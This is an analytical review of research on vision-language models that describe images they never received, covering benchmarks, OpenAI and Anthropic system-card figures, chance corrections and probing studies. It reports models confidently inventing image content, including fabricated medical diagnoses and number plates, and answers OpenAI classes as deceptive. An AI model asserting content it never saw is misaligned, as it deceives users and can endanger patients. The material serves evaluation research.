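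The incentive and circuit accounts are mostly compatible. Grading can explain why developers produce models that tend to answer, and the circuit describes how that tendency works inside them. Incentives alone cannot explain why Nguyen and colleagues' models refused about a third of the answerable questions, since a model trained purely for accuracy would never abstain. Those models had evidently learned to abstain but were bad at choosing when. A different penalty would change how confident a model must be before it answers, but the model would still need to estimate its chances of being right more accurately.

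The accounts also cover partly different errors. Other people know the answers to Kalai's questions about birthdays, whereas no reader could answer many of the questions used by Nguyen and colleagues. Training two copies of a model under different scoring rules and comparing their margins would test the connection directly.

### What abstention costs

Many remedies do not require retraining. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and groups the methods by what they change: the evidence supplied, the token scores, the model's internal activity, the claims in a finished draft, or the decision to answer. Only three of the works are mainly about that decision. Huang notes that searching for a document can supply a missing fact, but asking the same model repeatedly provides no independent evidence.

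Contrastive Decoding with Abstention, one of the methods Huang describes, runs the model with three kinds of prompt. One relies on its memory, another supplies a document, and the third tells it to abstain. The program combines their logits:

combined logit = a × memory logit + b × document logit + (1 − a − b) × abstention logit

The weights a and b depend on how confident the model is with each source. If they are 0.2 and 0.1, the abstention prompt has the remaining weight of 0.7. A wrong answer can still outweigh the abstention prompt if the model is confident in it.

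Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared two other approaches. One simply instructs the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The other leaves the prompt alone and adds a gate that blocks poorly supported answers, using the score

support deficit = 1 − (agreement + stability + coverage) / 3

Agreement measures how often repeated answers match, stability measures how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and coverage is the share of the answer's words found in the supplied text. The gate blocks any answer with a deficit above 0.55. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on 40 questions that called for abstention and 10 that it could answer from the text:

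| Method | Answered when it should have abstained | Refused an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Instruction | 0 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| Gate | 10 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 0 of 40 | 1 of 10 |

Seven of the gate's ten failures came from questions with two contradictory sources. The model picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, so the gate treated the answer as well supported. The instruction worked better, but it caused one needless refusal in ten questions, and a rate estimated from so few questions is very uncertain. The study also used old models.

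Hintsanen also ran a larger test of 100 questions with no supporting text. The gate blocked at least 98 per cent of answers from each of three models, while GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction to abstain 62 per cent of the time. But the test counted every answer as a hallucination, including any that were correct, so a program that refused every question would have scored perfectly.

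## Descriptions of images that were never supplied, from 2025

When someone asks about an image but attaches none, a model should point out that the image is missing. To test this, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5, according to *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese version of OpenAI's August 2025 launch announcement for GPT-5.

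OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes training that probably accounts for much of the difference. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some requests referred to an image or other content that OpenAI had removed. Others relied on a broken web browser, or on software and hardware that the model could not reach. The table compares the two models, with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode:

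| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, charts removed | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive responses, browser broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, coding | 47% | 17% |
| Abstained when it should have (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

GPT-5 improved most on the kinds of problem it was trained on. It gained only nine points on AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. The training apparently taught the model to detect particular kinds of missing input, but did less to improve its general ability to recognise when it has no answer.

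Later models did worse on the chart test. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, the company separated prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model tried to answer without the chart:

| Prompts | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
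| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to a conflict between two instructions. A model required to answer with an integer cannot also report that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 followed the required format. This explains the gap between its two rates but not the rise from 34 to 54 per cent on lenient prompts. In samples of real conversations, GPT-5.2 was deceptive less often than GPT-5.1 (1.6 per cent against 7.7), so a model can become more honest overall while doing worse when images are missing.

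### What models learn about images from text

A model can describe a missing chart only if it already knows what charts usually contain. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, studied how much of this knowledge a language model acquires before it receives any images. In one experiment, they trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens of a single kind of text, such as law, code or food. They then connected each model to an image encoder and gave them all the same training with images.

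On the tests that depended most on vision, the models with the best scores, all above 42 per cent, had started with reasoning-heavy text (such as code and mathematics) or with text that describes the visible world (such as the arts and food). A small amount of visual description was important, but adding more soon stopped helping.

Han and colleagues' experiment shows that text alone can supply knowledge about the visual world. A model trained on many radiology reports has presumably learned what they mention, in which order, and which findings occur together, so it could write another without an X-ray. But Han and colleagues use "visual prior" to mean a capability, not a probability distribution, so their experiment does not establish what a model treats as probable in a particular missing image.

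Asadi and colleagues suggest that later training with images does little to stop this. That training rewards a right answer whether the model got it from the picture or from the wording of the question. If every question about a picture in training comes with one, the model has no chance to learn that a picture can be missing. This is a hypothesis, which they have not tested by changing how a model is trained.

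### Phantom-0

To measure how often models describe images they never received, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions with no images. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including retinal photographs, handwriting, birds and circuit diagrams. If a question could make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image. They sent the questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through APIs, with no other instructions.

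The mirage rate is the percentage of responses that neither mention a missing image nor express any doubt. All the models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged more than 60 per cent across the categories. Newer versions of a model did not always have lower rates than older ones.

Ordinary additions to the prompt made the problem worse. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in image tests, raised most mirage rates to between 90 and 100 per cent. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. The models detected missing images more often in chat applications than through APIs, but adding that line removed the advantage. The line is false, but it is evidence that an image was attached, so a model that relies on it has less basis for concluding that the image is missing.

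Models often gave different descriptions of the same missing image. When asked to name a celestial object, GPT-4.1 described Saturn and its rings, Gemini-3-Pro described the polar ice cap of Mars, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the dark plains of the Moon. Gemini-3-Pro identified the language of a newspaper as Spanish, but as Chinese with a lower reasoning setting. As in the earlier kidney example, each model seems to have made one guess and added details to match. Gemini-3-Pro also gave a Texas number plate as BYR 3342 and the size of a crowd as exactly 98 people. These answers are exact because their form requires it. A number plate, for example, has to consist of particular letters and digits.

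The mirage rate is an imperfect measure because it counts every response that neither expresses doubt nor mentions a missing image. A model that refused to give a diagnosis on safety grounds, or that answered from general knowledge, could therefore count as having described an image.

### Missing scans that show disease

Asadi and colleagues also examined which diagnoses a model invents. They asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis, falsely stating that they had attached one. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: chest X-rays, brain scans, heart tracings, tissue slides and photographs of moles. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

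The researchers call this a bias towards disease, and it is one relative to the patients who might use such a program. But doctors publish images mainly because they show something worth teaching. Suppose that 40 per cent of the mole photographs discussed in a model's training text show melanoma, compared with 2 per cent of those that worried people take at home. A model that reported melanoma 40 per cent of the time would match its training text but report it 20 times too often for its users. The prompt also asked for a diagnosis, which may have made the model less likely to answer "normal". The result comes from one model and one prompt wording, and GPT-5's invented chest X-ray report described no abnormalities.

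The model gave many different diagnoses across the 200 repetitions, which shows how uncertain its output is. But a patient who asks once receives only one diagnosis, with no sign that asking again might produce another.

### Why OpenAI's rate for GPT-5 was so much lower

OpenAI's rate for GPT-5 was 9 per cent, but on Phantom-0 the model's rate was above 60. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | OpenAI | Asadi and colleagues |
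|---|---|---|
| Questions | Charts in scientific papers | 20 categories of image |
| GPT models | With reasoning | With and without reasoning |
| Counted as a failure | Responses classified as deceptive | Responses with no doubt and no mention of a missing image |

GPT-5's training probably matters too. OpenAI had rewarded it for admitting that content was missing, and the training examples may have been more like the chart questions than like requests to name a bird or transcribe a note. It is also hard to give a plausible answer about a particular value in a chart without seeing the chart, whereas almost any common species is a plausible answer for the bird.

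Neither study isolated the cause, but both found that small changes in a prompt have large effects. Strict output requirements raised GPT-5.2's rate by 35 points, and a single instruction raised the rates of most models on Phantom-0 above 90 per cent. Both figures for GPT-5 may therefore be accurate, but neither is a fixed property of the model. To measure how much each difference contributes, researchers would need to ask GPT-5 both sets of questions with the same settings and apply both criteria to every response.

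### High scores without images

Phantom-0 has no correct answers, because there is nothing to be right about. To find out how often a model is right without an image, Asadi and colleagues removed the pictures or videos from six published tests and ran four models on them. They define

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual tests ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with medical tests towards the top. The prompts told the models to answer from the image, and some required them to choose exactly one option, so a model could not abstain without disobeying. The scores therefore measure how well a model can answer from the text alone, not how readily it claims to see something.

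On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 (43.8 per cent) correctly without the images. With them it scored 61.5 per cent. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, was 0.71.

Some of those 456 answers were lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues give the options as A to E, so random guessing would score about 20 per cent. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives

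corrected score = (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 0.57

If every question had only four options, chance would be 25 per cent and the corrected score 0.51. In either case, the text still accounts for about half of what GPT-5.1 achieved beyond guessing. The published counts allow the same calculation for three models and three tests. The other two tests are MedXpertQA-MM, with five-option medical questions, and MMMU-Pro, with four-option questions in 30 academic subjects. Each cell gives the mirage score first and the corrected score second:

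| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.71, 0.57 | 0.67, 0.52 | 0.63, 0.45 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.71, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.73, 0.57 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.47, 0.25 | 0.49, 0.31 | 0.55, 0.35 |

Gemini-3-Pro's performance depended much less on the text than that of the other two. It may have refused more questions without images, in which case subtracting chance overcorrects its score, but its uncorrected scores are also the lowest.

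Correcting for chance weakens one of the study's main claims. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding images. Their counts are inconsistent with this in two cases, perhaps because the counts come from a separate run. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1 per cent on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9 per cent and gained 39.9 points. After subtracting chance, the claim holds for only five of the nine combinations of model and test in the table.

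Chance matters even more for VQA-RAD, a radiology test with 430 yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, which is 0.71 of the accuracy of a model that scores 70 per cent with the images. The researchers suggest that medical tests have high mirage scores because medicine depends heavily on statistics and because expert questions are hard to write. For VQA-RAD, the yes-or-no format is a simpler explanation for at least part of the score.

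### When models know that they are guessing

To find questions that do not need an image, test designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out without saying so. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests when it was told that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. If the warning made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

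MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 still answered 47.9 per cent of the benchmark's questions correctly without images. Asking a model to guess evidently does not reveal everything it can get from the text.

The researchers propose that a model reasons cautiously from the question when it is guessing, but also draws on hidden patterns in the test when it behaves as though it has an image. Other explanations also fit the results. The extra instruction included a notice that the image was missing, a request for a guess and a request for written reasons, and any of the three could have lowered accuracy. A model may also reason less carefully when a prompt calls its answer a guess. Varying the three parts separately would show which one matters.

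### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Models can learn the hidden patterns in a test directly. ReXVQA has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot receive images, on 100,000 of the test's public questions and answers. The model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

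On held-out questions, the trained model outperformed every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote explanations that referred to features of the missing X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

The comparison with doctors was unequal because the model had practised on 100,000 questions of the same kind and could have learned which options tend to be correct. For example, if wrong options name rare diseases more often than right ones do, choosing the most ordinary finding would be a good strategy. The radiologists had no such practice and were trying to read the X-rays. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about medical skill, but strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA does not require an image. It also shows that a program that has never processed a picture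 can produce a convincing visual explanation.

### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose to repair existing tests with a filter called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole test without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If training data for the test exist, optionally train a text-only model on them and remove the questions that it can answer.
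4. Run the models on the remaining questions with images.

They skipped the third step when they applied B-Clean to three tests. The filter removed about three-quarters of each, and accuracy with images changed as follows:

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 240 of 1,042 | 514 of 2,000 | 428 of 1,730 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% to 15.4% | 65.5% to 41.1% | 76.0% to 67.1% |
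| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% to 22.1% | 65.9% to 39.1% | 68.0% to 68.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% to 23.2% | 77.8% to 52.3% | 81.0% to 72.8% |

The filter would have removed many questions even if the text held no clues to the answers. With five options, a model that guesses is wrong 80 per cent of the time, so all three models would be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, of the questions. The filter would discard the other 49 per cent because at least one model guessed correctly. With ten models, it would discard 89 per cent.

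The MicroVQA counts suggest that luck played a large part there too. If each model's correct answers had been independent of the other models', about 21 per cent of the questions would have survived. The actual figure was 23 per cent, so the models had little tendency to get the same questions right. MicroVQA may have no distinct group of faulty questions to remove. Instead, the text of many questions could help a little, for example by ruling out two of the five options.

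### Scores below chance

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent on the cleaned MicroVQA (37 of 240 questions), below the 20 per cent (48 questions) that guessing should average. Scores on this many questions typically vary by 2.6 percentage points through luck, so the shortfall could be accidental, but the filter also tends to push scores below the guessing rate.

B-Clean keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answer to the same question might score 44 per cent on the full test, but it would score zero after cleaning because it would repeat every mistake. If it instead guessed afresh each time, it would score about 20 per cent. If GPT-5.1 repeated its earlier mistake on 23 per cent of the remaining questions and guessed the rest, it would score 15.4 per cent. A score below chance is therefore a sign that the image often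 failed to change the answer, and doesn't show that the image made the model worse than guessing.

The filter also removes many questions for which the image did help. On the full test with images, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 questions correctly. B-Clean removed 604 of these and kept 37. Without images, GPT-5.1 had answered only 456 of all the removed questions correctly. Assuming that the published figures come from the same set of answers, B-Clean kept only 37 questions that GPT-5.1 got right only with the image, and discarded at least 148 others like them because another model had answered them without it.

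The remaining questions are the hardest in the test, and a disproportionate share of them may have wrong answer keys. Good models will tend to miss a question with a wrong key whether or not they see the image, so the question is likely to remain after cleaning. Thirty wrong keys would affect 3 per cent of the original MicroVQA, but if 25 of them remained, they would affect 10 per cent of the cleaned version.

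Asadi and colleagues caution that scores after cleaning are meaningful only for comparing the models used in the filter. Even those comparisons are uncertain, because the margins were small on the two of three tests where the order of the models changed. Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions, on MMMU-Pro, and GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini-2.5-Pro by about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM.

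### Looking for mirages inside the network

A model that receives an image might still answer as though it had none. Ben-Levi and colleagues tried to detect this from the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. Using their comparison of responses with and without the image, they labelled each response that the model gave with it:

| Label | Response without the image | Response with the image |
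|---|---|---|
| Mirage-like | Answers | Same answer, with a word similarity above 0.7 |
| Not mirage-like | Expresses doubt or asks for the image | Any |
| Ambiguous (excluded) | Answers | Different answer or wording |

Word similarity compares how often each word occurs in the two responses, with a maximum of 1. These labels are still a proxy, because a correct reading can match a blind guess.

A classifier might learn to recognise certain topics or styles of question instead of mirages. To make this harder, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. When one wording led to a mirage-like response and another did not, they paired the two responses, so both had the same image and nearly the same question.

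They then trained four kinds of probe, which are small classifiers that predict the label from a network's activity:

- **Linear.** This takes a weighted sum of the activity at one layer.
- **Two-layer.** This is a small neural network, which can also find patterns that a weighted sum would miss.
- **All layers.** This takes a weighted sum of the activity at every layer together.
- **Difference.** This subtracts the activity without the image from the activity with it, then takes a weighted sum.

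As a control, they trained a simple classifier on the words in the responses. The table gives the accuracy for Qwen when trained on the pairs, with the probes applied to the residual stream. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Classifier | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Two-layer | 72.4% | 59.6% | 57.4% |
| All layers | 67.4% | 53.4% | 50.6% |
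| Difference | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Words only | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |

For Ovis, the linear probe scored between 65 and 75 per cent and the difference probe between 71 and 97 per cent. The two-layer probe was no better than the linear one overall, which suggests that any signal is simple.

The difference probe's high accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the label depends on what the model does without the image and this probe receives the activity from that condition. It may be detecting that the model was about to ask for the image, which is how the researchers defined the second label. The linear probe is the better test because it uses only activity recorded with the image present, but outside VQA-RAD its advantage over the word classifier was small in several cases. Ben-Levi and colleagues state that linear probes beat the word classifier in every comparison, but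 their results for Ovis on MedXpertQA include an exception. In that comparison, which used 18 training examples, a probe on the feed-forward layers scored 63.3 per cent and the word classifier scored 66.7.

### Two proposed kinds of mirage

The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, and Ben-Levi and colleagues think this is because there are two kinds of mirage. In what they call textual bias, the model answers from the question and ignores the image. In what they call a spurious image, the model constructs false visual content internally and answers from that. They suggest that VQA-RAD produces mostly spurious images, while the other tests produce a mixture of both kinds, which would be harder for one probe to separate.

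Their evidence is indirect. GPT-5-mini judged whether a person would need the image to answer each question. Among questions that led to mirages, this was so for 98 per cent in VQA-RAD, 58 per cent in MMMU-Pro and 50 per cent in MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the question's text helps the model find the right answer a:

PHI = log P(a | question) − log P(a | "What is the answer?")

PHI stands for Prior Harnessing Index. If the question raises the probability of the right answer from 20 to 40 per cent, PHI is log 2, or about 0.69. For Ovis, PHI averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question made the right answer less probable. The researchers infer that Ovis could not have relied on the text on VQA-RAD, so it must have made up an image.

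A model can have a negative PHI without forming an internal image. The wording of a question such as "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" might make "yes" more probable even when the right answer is "no", and a model that said "yes" for that reason would still be answering from the text. The probes may also work better on VQA-RAD because its questions are short and come from one medical field. If the problem with the other two tests were that they mix questions people need an image to answer with questions they don't, training probes only on the first kind should have improved accuracy, but it did not. The researchers also found no signal in the image encoder or in the layers that convert its output for the language model, so any false image would have to arise later in the network.

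Ben-Levi and colleagues accept that the division is a hypothesis and that they have only correlations. They are less cautious in their abstract in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, where they write that spurious images "live in the model's visual representations". To test for causation, researchers would change the activity that the probe identifies and observe the effect. If the linear probe has found a direction that makes a model disregard its image, removing that direction should make the answer depend more on which image the model receives, while removing random directions of the same size should not. To support the idea of a spurious image, researchers would also need to recover its content. For example, they could predict from the activity that a model is about to describe Mars and not Saturn, and then change the description by changing that activity.

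### A sounder image-removal test

Asadi and colleagues recommend that developers routinely test models with each type of input removed, keep test questions private or replace them regularly, and report how much difference the input makes. Together with the problems described above, this suggests the following procedure:

1. Write new questions about unpublished images, so that models cannot have memorised the answers.
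2. Find a second image for each question that changes the right answer, as VQA v2 did for photographs.
3. Ask each question with the first image, with the second, with a blank image and with no image. Keep the rest of the prompt the same and let the model say that it cannot answer. Test strict output formats separately.
4. Repeat every condition several times, because a model may describe Saturn in one run and Mars in the next.
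5. Sort the responses without an image into those that report it missing, those that hedge, those that answer from general knowledge and those that describe an image. Have people check a sample.
6. Compare accuracy without images with chance, and with a text-only model trained on similar questions.
7. Count how often the answer changes correctly from one image to the other, and how often the model reports a missing image when it has one.

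The last step shows changes that average accuracy can't. With images, GPT-5.1 answered about 185 more MicroVQA questions correctly, but this is a net figure. The model might have corrected 185 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 285 and spoiled 100. Counting false reports of a missing image also prevents a developer from lowering the mirage rate simply by making the model report missing images more often.

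### What reduces mirages

An application can count its attachments without using a model. If it finds none, it can stop the request or tell the model that nothing is attached. This check takes little computation and should catch a failed upload, provided the count does not rely on the same faulty record as the prompt. It will not catch an image that arrives blank or belongs to another patient.

GPT-5's result on CharXiv suggests that training can work, but GPT-5.2's rates of 54 and 89 per cent show that the improvement may not carry over to later models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a broader test of 500 prompts that refer to absent attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 91.8 per cent.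 These prompts are not limited to images, so the results cannot be compared directly with those on Phantom-0.

Relaxing the output format can also help, at least for some models. With a relaxed format, GPT-5.2 answered 35 percentage points fewer chart questions, but GPT-5.1 answered almost as many as before.

A program can also run the model twice, with and without the image, and reject the answer if the two runs agree too closely. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study that used this approach with models for heart images. A coordinating program compared each model's response with its responses to reworded questions, to altered inputs and to no image. Individually, the models had mirage rates similar to those on Phantom-0. The combined system had a mirage rate of zero, and its diagnoses remained as accurate as before.

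Comparing only the final answers would reject too many of them. If 80 per cent of a clinic's X-rays are normal and the model answers "normal" without an image, a correct reading of a normal X-ray will match that guess, even though the image may have raised the probability of "normal" from, say, 80 to 97 per cent. In 20 runs without the image and 20 with it, the model would answer "normal" about 16 and 19 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 200 runs of each, the counts would be about 160 and 194, which is clear evidence that the image mattered, but checking one X-ray this way takes 400 responses. A developer who can read the model's probabilities directly needs only two responses.
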